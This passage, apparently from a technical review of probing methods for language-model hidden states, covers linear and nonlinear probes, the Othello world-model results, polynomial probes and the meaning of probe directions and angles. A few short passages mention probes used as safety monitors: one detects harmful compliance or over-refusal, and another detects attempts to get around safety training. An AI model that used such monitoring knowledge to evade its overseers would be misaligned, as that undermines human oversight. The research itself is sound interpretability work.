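| One random label per word | Memorising words would have been enough | A clue shared by many words or texts |
| Same network with random weights | The network's shape and the identity of the words are enough | A different property that training also put there |
| Another trained model | Any competent model would show the same | One model reading the same text in more detail |
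| Only the words or characters of the text | Those surface features are enough | A clue that takes more processing to detect |

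## Should a probe be linear or nonlinear?

Linear and nonlinear probes did about equally well on Hewitt and Liang's real part-of-speech tags. The choice of probe matters much more when only the nonlinear one succeeds. The model may store the property in a way that no weighted sum can pick out, or it may store only the information from which the probe computes the property. Many researchers avoid this problem by using only linear probes, often justifying the choice with the linear representation hypothesis.

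### The linear representation hypothesis

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents each feature of its input, such as grammatical gender or a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge, as a direction in the space of hidden states. Moving a hidden state along that direction makes the feature stronger, and a linear probe can measure how far along it a hidden state lies. The idea goes back to word vectors of the early 2010s, where the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out that how well such analogies worked depended on the test. One well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one collection and fewer than 30% in a larger one. They also counted 11 new papers that used the hypothesis's name in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

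The linear representation hypothesis, that models represent features as directions in their hidden states, has a strong version that covers all features and a weak version that covers only some. One counterexample would refute the strong version, but none can refute the weak one, because its defenders can always reply that it doesn't cover that feature. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) considers the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformers, but finds plenty of evidence that directions approximate some features well.

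*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) divides the hypothesis differently, into the claim that models store features as directions and the claim that a linear map can recover them. If a model packs more features into a hidden state than it has coordinates, the directions must overlap, and a weighted sum meant to read one feature also picks up a little of the others. A nonlinear decoder can then do better, even though the storage is linear. The paper proves that this gap between linear and nonlinear decoding exists, but also that the number of features a linear map can recover may still grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

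### Two arguments for linear probes

The first argument for a linear probe is that it can do little by itself. It adds up evidence from each coordinate and can't make the effect of one coordinate depend on the value of another. This limits what the probe can learn, though Hewitt and Liang's linear probe still learned most of the tags they had assigned to words at random.

The second argument is that the model's own layers read hidden states much as a linear probe does. Attention and feedforward steps both start by multiplying the hidden state by matrices. Each neuron in the feedforward step computes a weighted sum, as a linear probe does, and then applies a nonlinear function. If a feature lies along a direction, any neuron can pick it up, and different neurons can pick up different combinations of features. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* adds that most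 models regularly rescale their hidden states to a standard size. This rescaling would remove information in a vector's length but preserve information in its direction.

This second argument is weaker than it seems, because the weighted sums are only the first half of a feedforward step. The whole step has the same form as the usual nonlinear probe, with one hidden layer, so the model could in principle compute by the next layer whatever a small neural network can extract from a hidden state. Linear probes are a good guide to what a single neuron can detect immediately, but they may miss things that the model could compute one step later.

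### A label that defeats every linear probe

The simplest case where linear and nonlinear probes disagree is the earlier example, in which two coordinates, x and y, are each +1 or −1 and the label is positive when they match. The label is therefore the sign of xy. This function is exclusive-or with the two answers swapped.

To see why every linear probe fails, write its score as s = w₁x + w₂y + b. The two positive points are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the probe needs

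w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0

Adding these gives b > 0. The two negative points, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), require

w₁ − w₂ + b < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

and adding these gives b < 0. No choice of weights satisfies all four conditions. A linear probe can get three of the four points right, for example with s = x + y − 1, but the usual training methods don't find even that. Both classes have their average at (0, 0), so the difference-of-means direction is zero, and logistic regression does no better than guessing. A probe with a single quadratic term, s = xy, classifies all four points correctly.

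Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, ran this test after mapping the two coordinates into 64 dimensions with a random linear map and a shift. A linear probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 0.501, and a quadratic probe had 1.000. The paper also generalises the example to 2N points spaced evenly around a circle and labelled alternately positive and negative, which is exclusive-or when N = 2. For every N from 2 to 8, polynomials of degree N − 1 did no better than chance, while those of degree N reached at least 0.985.

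In this example, a linear probe could decode both x and y perfectly. But a researcher who used it to look only for the product would conclude that the hidden states contained nothing relevant. With a nonlinear probe, the same researcher might conclude that the model had computed the product, when it had only stored x and y.

### Othello: black and white, or mine and yours?

Something very similar happened in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), one of the best-known probing experiments. The experiment trained a small language model, with 8 layers and 512 numbers in each hidden state, on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. The training data contained only lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated games, with one token per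 move, such as "A4". It included neither the rules nor any description of the board, yet the model learned to predict legal next moves, and its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Another version was trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. It did nearly as well, so the model hadn't simply memorised games.

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates above 20% at every layer, not far below their rate of about 27% on a model with random weights. The error rate of nonlinear probes fell to 1.7%. The probe alone didn't seem to explain this, because nonlinear probes still had error rates of at least 25% on the random model. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained model kept track of the board, but not in a simple linear form.

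In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move, because the model predicts both players' moves. The same disc is therefore "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at best layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0 |
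| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7 |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6 |

The linear probe struggles because colour is an exclusive-or of two features, whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let o be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Then the product o × t is +1 for every black disc and −1 for every white one. If the model stores o and t along separate directions, a linear probe can't recover colour from them. The score of 75% is consistent with this explanation. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognised all of these and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 76% of the time.

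The nonlinear probes had apparently been doing the last multiplication themselves. The comparison with random weights couldn't reveal this, because a random network doesn't compute who owns each disc, so a probe that multiplies has nothing useful to multiply. The comparison did support the conclusion, which still stands, that training had put information about the board into the hidden states, but it couldn't show what form that information took.

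Evidence besides better probe scores supports the new labels. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads (the separate units in an attention step) that attended only to every second move, and so only to one player's moves. They could also change how the model represented a disc's owner by adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to the hidden states. The model's predictions of legal moves on the altered board then had 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 when the hidden states were left unchanged. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) suggests that the model might represent ownership because the rules for legal moves depend on which discs are the player's own, never on which are black. Linear probes for ownership worked in that study even on a single-layer model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) used different methods on several language models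 and also concluded that they learn the board.

### How much relabelling is fair?

The Othello result is usually taken as evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, but it also shows how hard the hypothesis is to refute. If a linear probe fails, someone may later find a different label on which it works. If any label is allowed, there will always be one that works, because one can define the label as the output of a linear probe. Nanda and colleagues had better reasons for their choice of label, but they accept that what counts as a natural feature may be "in the eye of the beholder". Their example is a model that calculates the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron equal to the square of the distance between them. One could equally call the neuron a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which the force depends on.

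Lee and colleagues want researchers to fix everything in advance: the model, the layer, the feature, the texts, and how much error they will tolerate. A feature y is then linearly represented if there are a matrix W and a vector b for which

E[loss(Wh(x) + b, y(x))] ≤ ε

where the average runs over the chosen texts x, h(x) is the hidden state, and ε is the tolerance. Suppose the loss is the error rate and ε is 1%. At the best layer of the Othello model, ownership passes with an error of 0.4%, and colour fails with an error of 25%. Both statements are true, and neither settles whether the model "represents the board linearly".

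This definition makes the hypothesis testable by turning it into a claim about what a linear probe can decode, so it has the weaknesses of any such claim. Under it, even Hewitt and Liang's untrained version of ELMo represents parts of speech linearly if the tolerance is 5%. Lee and colleagues distinguish whether a model represents a feature linearly from whether it uses that feature.

### Circles and onions

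Some features seem impossible to capture with a single direction, whatever reasonable label is used. Lee and colleagues' survey lists several. In the best-known example, Engels and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months of the year as well. A circle suits a repeating quantity because each day should be equally close to the next, including Sunday to Monday, and no ordering along a line can achieve that.

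A circle is still easy for linear probes, as long as they can use two coordinates. Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and suppose that day k lies at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

A linear probe for Wednesday can use the direction from the centre to Wednesday's point. Wednesday scores 1, its neighbours score 0.62, and the other days score lower, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Wednesday from the rest. The same method works for every other day. A linear probe can also predict the two coordinates perfectly.

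A linear probe has difficulty only if the label is the day's number. The best linear fit on this circle has an R² of 0.66. It predicts 2 for Monday and 4 for Sunday, because the two days are neighbours on the circle and a linear probe gives neighbours similar values. As in Othello, the same hidden states look linear or nonlinear depending on the label. Whether the circle counts against the linear representation hypothesis depends on whether a feature has to be one direction or can be a flat plane. The circle does count against the idea that adding a fixed vector always has the same meaning. The steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday both mean "one day later", but they point 154 degrees apart.

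Linear probes that identify each day of the week can't show that a model arranges the days in a circle, because they could work just as well if the model gave the days seven unrelated vectors. Even with unrelated vectors, probes could learn the circle's coordinates from their labels, as they could the latitudes of countries in Gurnee and Tegmark's maps. A fairer test would leave two of the days out of the training data.

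The features that recurrent networks store by magnitude are a harder case. These networks read a text one token at a time and keep everything they need in one vector, which they update at each step. According to the survey, Csordás and colleagues (2024) found that one type, the gated recurrent unit, encodes the positions of tokens in concentric layers, like an onion. Here is a toy version with a single coordinate. The network has to remember two tokens, each A or B. It counts A as +1 and B as −1, stores the first token at full size and adds the second at a tenth of that size:

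| Tokens | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored value | 1.1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −1.1 |

A linear probe can read the first token from the sign of the stored value h. But from the lowest value to the highest, the second token runs B, A, B, A, so no single threshold can separate the As from the Bs. A cubic probe can separate them, because h³ − h is positive for both As and negative for both Bs. One could also work out the first token, subtract its contribution, and read the second token from what is left, which is like peeling the onion. Unlike the circle, this representation has no second coordinate that would help a linear probe.

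It's unclear how much this matters for current language models. Rescaling would destroy information held in a vector's overall length, but not in the relative sizes of its parts. The survey's only example of an onion is from a recurrent network, while it lists more examples of curved arrangements in transformers. In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters represent the numbers in two-digit additions on a spiral, and Lei and Cooper found a spiral for the periodic table in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. A spiral can combine a repeating quantity, such as the last digit, with one that keeps growing.

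### What does it mean when the nonlinear probe wins?

For many properties, nonlinear probes do no better than linear ones. Tehenan and colleagues trained both kinds to decode spatial relations from their Llama model, and the linear probes did as well as the nonlinear ones. Yang and colleagues tried small neural networks in preliminary experiments on viewpoint rotation, reached the same conclusions as with linear probes, and kept the linear ones. Even when the results match, the nonlinear probe is a useful check because it could have found something the linear probe missed.

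When a nonlinear probe outperforms a linear one, there are at least three possible explanations. The hidden states may have a curved or layered arrangement, the nonlinear probe may be combining features that the model stores separately, or it may be memorising, which a control task can help detect. The Othello example suggests investigating the second possibility by identifying the features the nonlinear probe could be combining and testing whether linear probes can decode each of them. If they can, the gap between the probes is not evidence that the model itself has combined those features.

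A linear method can also fail on facts that a model has learned well. The survey describes work by Merullo and colleagues (2025), who tried to use a linear map to predict the hidden state for the answer to a factual question from the hidden state for its subject. This worked for relations whose subjects and answers often occur together in the training data, such as countries and their capitals. It failed for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives, although an earlier study had found that models learn both kinds of fact well. Linearity may depend on how often something appears in the training data as well as on what kind of thing it is.

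There are endlessly many nonlinear probes, including small neural networks, polynomials, and the kernel probes that some researchers use for syntax, so it would be useful to have a reason to prefer some to others. Research on what information models use has a similar problem, known as the non-linear representation dilemma.

### Why polynomials are special

A model's coordinates are partly arbitrary. Two language models can have different hidden states yet always give the same scores to every possible next token. For example, one model might use values twice as large as the other's and halve the weights that read them. Lee and Kondor argue from this that if a type of probe can find a property in one of these models, it should also be able to find it in the other.

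Their first theorem describes how much the hidden states of such models can differ at the last step, where the model multiplies its final vector h by a readout matrix Λ to get a score for each token. Let the second model have the vectors h′ and the matrix Λ′. The scores are equal, so for every input

Λ′h′ = Λh

Assume that both vectors have d coordinates, that both matrices have rank d, and that the vectors h for different inputs span the whole space. Now choose d tokens whose rows in Λ are linearly independent. Put these rows into a square matrix L and the corresponding rows of Λ′ into a square matrix V. The assumptions guarantee that V is invertible as well. Then Vh′ = Lh, and therefore

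h′ = V⁻¹Lh

The matrix V⁻¹L is the same for every input, so a single invertible linear map converts one model's final vectors into the other's. If the readout also adds a constant to each token's score, the two sets of vectors can differ by a shift, and the conversion is an affine map, h′ = Gh + c. A similar result holds if only the models' token probabilities match. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, but subtracting one fixed token's score from all the others removes that amount.

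The second theorem is about which kinds of probe remain the same kind after such a change of coordinates. Linear probes do, since substituting h′ = Gh + c into the score w·h′ + b gives (Gᵀw)·h + (w·c + b), which is another linear probe. Quadratic polynomials do too, since (ah + c)² = a²h² + 2ach + c² contains only terms of degree 2 or less. Probes built from a finite set of sine waves don't, because stretching the axis turns sin(h) into sin(2h), sin(3h) and so on, and weighted sums of a finite set of functions can't produce them all.

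Lee and Kondor consider families of continuous score functions that are closed under addition and multiplication by constants, finite-dimensional, and stable under every invertible affine map. They prove that each such family, except the one containing only zero, consists of all polynomials up to some degree ℓ. No polynomial up to that degree can be left out because the maps generate the missing terms. For example, shifting h₁² produces h₁ and a constant, and mixing the coordinates produces h₁h₂. Linear probes, with ℓ = 1, are the simplest of these families whose scores depend on the hidden state.

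The theorem excludes the usual nonlinear probe, a small neural network with a fixed number of hidden units, only because adding two such probes gives one with twice as many hidden units, which violates the condition about addition. The symmetry doesn't rule these probes out, because their first layer can absorb any change of coordinates, which makes them stable under affine maps. Lee and Kondor also require a particular kind of simplicity, and a researcher could reasonably measure simplicity in some other way. The theorem doesn't determine which polynomial degree to use. Polynomials of high enough degree can fit any finite set of labelled points, so a researcher still needs the usual controls.

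### Quadratic probes in practice

Full quadratic probes quickly become too large as hidden states grow. For hidden states of 5,120 numbers, a quadratic probe has about 13 million coefficients. Even at 512 numbers, Lee and Kondor needed 44 minutes to train one, compared with 38 seconds for a linear probe, and at 768 the training didn't finish within their limits. The quadratic probe was also no better than the linear one at their task, telling singular words from plural ones.

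They mostly use a smaller version, which multiplies two linear scores and adds a third:

s = α(u·h + u₀)(v·h + v₀) + w·h + w₀

This probe has about 15,000 coefficients for 5,120 inputs. It can solve exclusive-or, with one factor depending on x and the other on y, and it keeps its form under any affine map. But the sum of two such probes generally contains two products, so this family, like the small neural networks, fails the theorem's condition about addition.

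Their main test on language models is subject–verb agreement. The label is true when the subject and verb are both singular or both plural, so this is another exclusive-or problem. Using three small Pythia models, they first trained 30 linear probes for properties such as number, tense and part of speech. They applied these probes to the subject and to the verb, which gave 60 scores for each pair, and trained further probes on those scores. They also trained a linear probe and a restricted quadratic probe directly on the pair of hidden states. The quadratic probe, as they describe it for a companion experiment, multiplies each coordinate of one hidden state by the same coordinate of the other.

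| AUROC for agreement | Pythia-70m | Pythia-160m | Pythia-410m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 scores, linear | 0.733 | 0.740 | 0.755 |
| 60 scores, single product | 0.901 | 0.930 | 0.955 |
| 60 scores, full quadratic | 0.819 | 0.855 | 0.872 |
| Hidden states, linear | 0.677 | 0.639 | 0.636 |
| Hidden states, coordinate products | 0.703 | 0.694 | 0.723 |

On the 60 scores, the single product improves on the linear probe by 16.8 to 20.0 points. On the hidden states, the quadratic terms add only 2.6 to 8.7 points. The large gain therefore comes from a quadratic probe that builds on 30 other probes, each trained on its own labels. The full quadratic probe can express everything the single product can, but it overfitted, with an AUROC of at least 0.995 on the training pairs.

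The experiment shows clearly that a linear probe is the wrong tool for a label of this kind, but it isn't evidence that the models represent agreement by a product. To stop the probes from recognising sentences, Lee and Kondor paired each subject with a verb from a different sentence, so the model never processed the two words together and could not have compared them. The model supplied the number of each word, and the probe compared them. Their test on sentences like "A is true. B is false. C is true." has a similar limit. Exclusive-or needed degree 2 at every layer they tried, which they take to be a property of the task. But the probes were given only the scores for A, B and C. If some layer had computed the exclusive-or and stored it along a separate direction, where a linear probe could find it, this test would have missed it.

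Combining scores in this way can be useful whether or not the model does it. Lee and Kondor built a monitor to detect conversations where a model goes along with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. The label depends on both whether the request is risky and whether the model refused. A linear combination of the two scores reached an AUROC of 0.906, and adding their product raised it to 0.976. For properties of a single word, such as being a singular noun that is the subject of its sentence, quadratic terms added 0.2 to 2.0 points, and cubic terms added at most 0.1 more.

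### The theorem covers only the final readout

The theorem about affine maps assumes that two models give identical scores on every input, which two separately trained models never do. Lee and Kondor extend it to approximate agreement. If the models' scores differ by a root mean square of ε over inputs, a linear map can match their final vectors to within ε/σ, where σ measures how strongly the second model's readout responds to the direction that affects it least. With ε = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, the matched vectors could still be 5 units apart. Two models with nearly identical scores can therefore have final vectors that differ greatly along directions that barely affect the output.

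More seriously, the theorem applies only to the vector that enters the readout, because only a single matrix multiplication follows it. Vectors from earlier layers still pass through nonlinear steps, which could undo a nonlinear difference between two models. Lee and Kondor say the symmetries of middle layers may be weaker, richer or only approximate, and might justify other kinds of probe. Yet most of their experiments on language models use hidden states from the middle layers or from three quarters of the way up, so they don't test the theorem where it holds. Lee and colleagues find the same mismatch across the field. The mathematical arguments for linear representations concern the last layer, while experiments usually find the clearest linear representations in the middle, and nobody has fully explained why.

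Some evidence suggests that affine maps work approximately below the readout. Lee and Kondor trained 11 linear probes on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and moved them to a Mistral model of similar size, using a linear map fitted on unlabelled texts that both models had processed. On five properties, the transferred probes had AUROCs from 0.67 for attempts to get around a model's safety training to 0.97 for sentiment. On a model with random weights, four of the five were close to chance. The experiment tests only the few directions that the 11 probes use, so the rest of the hidden states could be related in any way.

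In a middle layer, the Othello model stores who owns each disc. A second model could make exactly the same predictions but store each disc's colour there, along with whose turn it is, and multiply them in a later layer. If ownership o and turn t are each coded as ±1, colour is o × t, and no affine map converts (o, t) into (o × t, t). A linear probe for colour would fail on the first model and succeed on the second, and a linear probe for ownership would do the reverse. The polynomial degree a probe needs would depend on the order in which each model does its calculations, even though their predictions are the same.

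## What does the direction of a trained probe mean?

The weights w of a linear probe form a vector with as many coordinates as the hidden state, so they define a direction in the same space. Many researchers treat this as the direction in which the model represents the property, and measure angles between such directions to learn how the model relates different properties. A probe's accuracy gives little support for either practice, because probes with very different directions can be equally accurate.

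### Why a probe points away from the difference between classes

Let δ = μ₁ − μ₀ be the difference between the average hidden states of two classes. A difference-of-means probe uses δ as its weights. Logistic regression instead finds the weights that best separate the classes, and these also depend on how the hidden states vary within each class. The covariance matrix Σ describes this variation. Its diagonal contains the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries measure how much pairs of coordinates rise and fall together.

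Suppose that both classes follow normal distributions with the same Σ. The evidence that a hidden state h provides for class 1 over class 0 is then

log [p(h | 1) / p(h | 0)] = −½(h − μ₁)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₁) + ½(h − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₀)

The terms that contain h twice cancel, which leaves δᵀΣ⁻¹h plus a constant. This is the score of a linear probe with weights

w = Σ⁻¹δ

With the right constant, a classifier using these weights makes as few errors on average as any classifier can, linear or nonlinear. The weights point along δ only in special cases, such as when all coordinates vary equally and independently.

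Suppose two coordinates each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the class averages differ only in the first, so that δ = (1, 0). Inverting Σ gives w = (1, −0.9)/0.19, which points about 42 degrees away from δ. The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, so it can't distinguish them on its own. But it is strongly correlated with the noise in the first coordinate, so subtracting 0.9 times the second from the first cancels most of that noise. The class averages are one standard deviation apart along δ, which allows an accuracy of 69%, and 2.3 standard deviations apart along w, which allows 87%. Using the second coordinate therefore improves the probe, but a researcher who took w for the model's direction would wrongly conclude that the property lowers that coordinate.

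The penalty on large weights also changes the probe's direction. A least-squares probe with a penalty λ per training example points along (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ. In this example, the angle between the probe's direction and δ shrinks from 42 degrees without a penalty to 24 degrees at λ = 1 and 5 degrees at λ = 9. Researchers usually choose λ for accuracy, so the direction they report depends partly on a setting they chose for another reason.

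### Filters and patterns

This problem also arises in neuroscience, where Haufe and colleagues (2014) pointed out that a classifier for brain recordings can give a large weight to a sensor that picks up only noise, because that sensor helps cancel the noise in others. They distinguished a filter, the weights that extract a signal, from a pattern, the way the signal shows up in the measurements. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to language models. A probe is a filter, part of a backward model that predicts the property from hidden states. The difference of means is a pattern, part of a forward model that predicts hidden states from the property.

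One can convert a filter into a pattern by multiplying it by the covariance of all the hidden states, with both classes pooled:

a = Cov(h)w

If the two classes in the example are equally common, Cov(h) has the rows (1.25, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). Multiplying it by (1, −0.9) gives (0.44, 0), which again points along δ.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* made this comparison for 150 probes, one for each of 25 tasks at three layers in each of two models. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The median cosine between the weights and the pattern was 0.30 (73 degrees) for the Llama model and 0.23 (77 degrees) for the Qwen model. These large angles are the main finding. The pattern and the difference of means had a median cosine of 0.99, but this agreement follows mostly from algebra,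 since the two directions are identical for a least-squares probe with no penalty.

Different ways of fitting a linear probe can give nearly perpendicular directions. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B contradictory instructions from a developer and a user, and probed for which of them the model would follow. Σ⁻¹δ reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97 at its best layer, logistic regression 0.92 and the difference of means δ 0.81. The last is barely better than the 0.80 reached by a classifier that saw only the type of conflict and the style of the prompts. Averaged over layers, the absolute cosine was only 0.02 between δ and Σ⁻¹δ, and 0.30 between Σ⁻¹δ and the logistic regression weights. The three directions therefore define three different boundaries, although the paper describes them as normals to the same separating hyperplane,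 which can have only one normal direction.

Differences of means are also easier to estimate because they require only two averages, whereas Σ for hidden states of 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and inverting it magnifies errors along the directions in which the hidden states vary least. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) fitted directions on separate halves of its data. For English texts in one model, the cosine between the directions from the two halves was 0.858 for differences of means and 0.516 for probe weights. For Hausa, the figures were 0.708 and 0.298. For Yoruba, neither method gave a reproducible direction, with cosines of 0.105 and −0.016. The size of the gap between the two methods may depend on the penalty, which the study kept fixed.

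### Angles depend on the units

The affine maps of the previous section change a probe's weights without changing its predictions. If h′ = Gh, then weights w′ = (Gᵀ)⁻¹w give the same score to every example, while differences of means become δ′ = Gδ. Filters and patterns therefore turn in different ways. Suppose that two properties have the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), both as filters and as patterns, and someone multiplies the second coordinate of every hidden state by 3:

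| | Before | Angle | After | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe weights | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 90° | (1, ⅓) and (1, −⅓) | 37° |
| Differences of means | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 90° | (1, 3) and (1, −3) | 143° |

Every example keeps its score and stays on the same side of each boundary. But a researcher who compares the weights could now report that the two properties are similar, while one who compares the means could report that they are nearly opposite.

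Standardising, the usual rescaling of coordinates before training, is a change of this kind. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) points out that a cosine gives the angle between two vectors only if both are in the same coordinate system, and that standardising two models separately puts them in different ones. Dividing each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation expresses the probe in the original units. In that study, the choice of scaling changed the cosines only slightly, by at most 0.025 at any layer, but one has to check this for each model.

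The angle between two vectors depends on an inner product, a rule for multiplying them to get a number. The ordinary rule, w·v, treats all coordinates as equally important and unrelated. Any symmetric positive definite matrix M defines another, wᵀMv, with its own angles. For two probes, M = Cov(h) is a sensible choice because the cosine then equals the correlation between their scores. No affine map can change that correlation. It does depend on the texts, because two properties that often occur together in them will have correlated scores, but researchers can at least see and vary the texts.

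Even in fixed coordinates, the angle between two probes can differ greatly from the angle between the features they read. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* writes a hidden state as a sum of representation vectors, one for each feature in the text. Suppose the vector for "cat" is (1, 0) and the vector for "happy" is (1, 1), so they are 45 degrees apart. A probe that reads "cat" without interference from "happy" must be perpendicular to the "happy" vector, so its weights are (1, −1). Likewise, the probe for "happy" is (0, 1), which is 135 degrees from the probe for "cat".

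The paper proves that this can go much further in high dimensions. For example, we can take nearly perpendicular vectors cᵢ of length 1, one for each feature, and two more such vectors, a\* and b\*, then represent feature i by cᵢ + 3a\* and read it with the probe cᵢ + 3b\*. The large shared parts, 3a\* and 3b\*, are nearly perpendicular to each other, so they hardly affect the scores and each probe still recovers its own feature. But each feature is about 84 degrees from its own probe, while any two features are only about 26 degrees apart, as are any two probes. The paper also shows that this is impossible if all the feature and probe vectors must be close to length 1 and the probes must still recover the features accurately. Ordinary probe training doesn't restrict the lengths in this way.

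### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose taking the inner product from the model's readout. The readout has a vector g for each token and gives the token the score g·h, so moving h along a direction a changes that score by g·a. The paper calls two concepts causally separable if they can vary freely, like English or French and male or female. It looks for an inner product that makes the directions of such concepts perpendicular, and arrives at

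⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀCb

where C is the covariance of the readout vectors across the vocabulary. This equals the covariance, across tokens, between the score changes from moving along a and from moving along b. The directions for "French" and "female" are perpendicular if the tokens that gain from one gain no more than others from the other. Probe weights multiply the hidden state just as the readout vectors do, so the matching rule for two probes is wᵀC⁻¹v. Changes of coordinates that preserve every token's score also preserve these inner products, which is a real advantage over the ordinary ones.

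There are several reasons for caution. The argument assumes that separable concepts vary independently across the vocabulary, and C weights every token equally, so a rare fragment of computer code counts as much as "the". Even if the independence assumption holds, more than one inner product meets the requirement, and the paper picks the simplest. The justification, like the theorem about affine maps, applies only at the readout. Finding that unrelated concepts are nearly perpendicular is weak evidence for the proposal, because almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in spaces this large.

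### What would chance give?

Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±1/√d. To see why, we can rotate the space so that the first direction lies along an axis, which makes the cosine equal to one coordinate of the second direction. The squares of the second direction's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the typical cosine is ±1/64, or about ±0.016, which corresponds to an angle within about a degree of 90.

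Near-perpendicular directions are therefore the default, so finding them doesn't show that a model represents two properties separately. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* gives a bound which implies that, if you draw nearly 20,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, there is at least a 50% chance that every pair has a cosine within ±0.1. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found a cosine of 0.02 between two directions for the same outcome, which is not far above chance.

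A cosine well above 0.016 may not be meaningful either, because hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, and differences of means tend to lie along the high-variance directions. If nearly all the variance were spread evenly over 100 directions, differences of means for random labels would typically have cosines of ±0.1. A better baseline comes from fitting directions to shuffled labels or unrelated properties, using the same texts and procedure.

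### Do six moral concepts share a direction?

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) draws conclusions about a model's moral concepts from the angles between probes. The study uses Moral Foundations Theory, which divides morality into six areas: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each area, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on OLMo-2 1B to separate moral sentences from neutral sentences of similar length, structure and topic.

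At layer 7 of 16, the average cosine between the six moral probes was 0.26, compared with 0.013 between six non-moral probes for properties such as tense, sentiment and topic. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model "integrates" the moral concepts through a shared moral component, rather than merging them or keeping them unrelated. A cosine of 0.26 would fit this picture if each probe had a cosine of about 0.51 with a common direction.

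Probes for unrelated properties can have similar directions if they all use the same neutral sentences, because each direction then includes a step away from the same neutral average. Suppose that the averages m₁ and m₂ for two properties and the neutral average n are mutually perpendicular and equally long. Then m₁ − n and m₂ − n have a cosine of 0.5, although the properties have nothing in common. When Reblitz-Richardson trained the six non-moral probes this way, their average cosine was 0.53. The moral probes avoid this artefact because each has its own neutral sentences.

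The non-moral probes show that the procedure doesn't create a shared direction by itself, but they are a poor comparison for the moral ones. Tense and topic have no obvious connection, whereas all six moral probes separate moral text from neutral text. Six probes that each separated text about a different kind of food from neutral text might well share a direction too. The shared component could also be emotion, since descriptions of cruelty or betrayal are upsetting. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the study didn't test this.

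Each probe also had only 64 training examples for 2,049 parameters, so many different directions would fit perfectly. The study refitted the probes on random resamples and found cosines of about 0.8 or more with the original directions at layers 6 to 15. But every resample came from the same 32 pairs of sentences and contained about 64% of them on average, so these cosines overstate how well the directions would agree on new sentences. The results also depend on the method. At layer 0, the average cosine was 0.22 for probe weights and 0.41 for differences of means. The differences of means are better evidence for a shared component than the weights, because they describe how the hidden states themselves differ.

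A second dataset gives more reason for doubt. Reblitz-Richardson computed differences of means on a larger OLMo model from 30 published descriptions of moral violations, five for each area. At layer 12, the directions for the same area in the two datasets had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21. Within the new dataset, the directions for *different* areas had average cosines of 0.42 to 0.62, depending on the layer. The direction seems to depend more on the dataset than on the moral concept. The high cosines within the new dataset are also weak evidence of a shared moral component, because all six areas were compared with the same neutral baseline, as in the artefact above.

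The study therefore shows that the six contrasts share something in these models, and that this comes from training, since the average cosine was only 0.06 before training. It doesn't show that what they share is moral, or that 0.26 measures how the models organise morality.

### Subspaces instead of single directions

Some properties need more than one direction. In *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, Hernandez and Andreas (2021) measured how many dimensions a grammatical property takes up in ELMo and BERT. They trained a linear map that compresses each hidden state to d numbers, together with a small neural network that predicts the label from those numbers. They looked for the smallest d that gave an accuracy within five percentage points of the best.

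| BERT, layer 8 | Dimensions, real labels | Dimensions, control labels |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 7 | 256 |
| Type of grammatical link between two words | 5 | 64 |
| Which word each word depends on | 13 | 12 |

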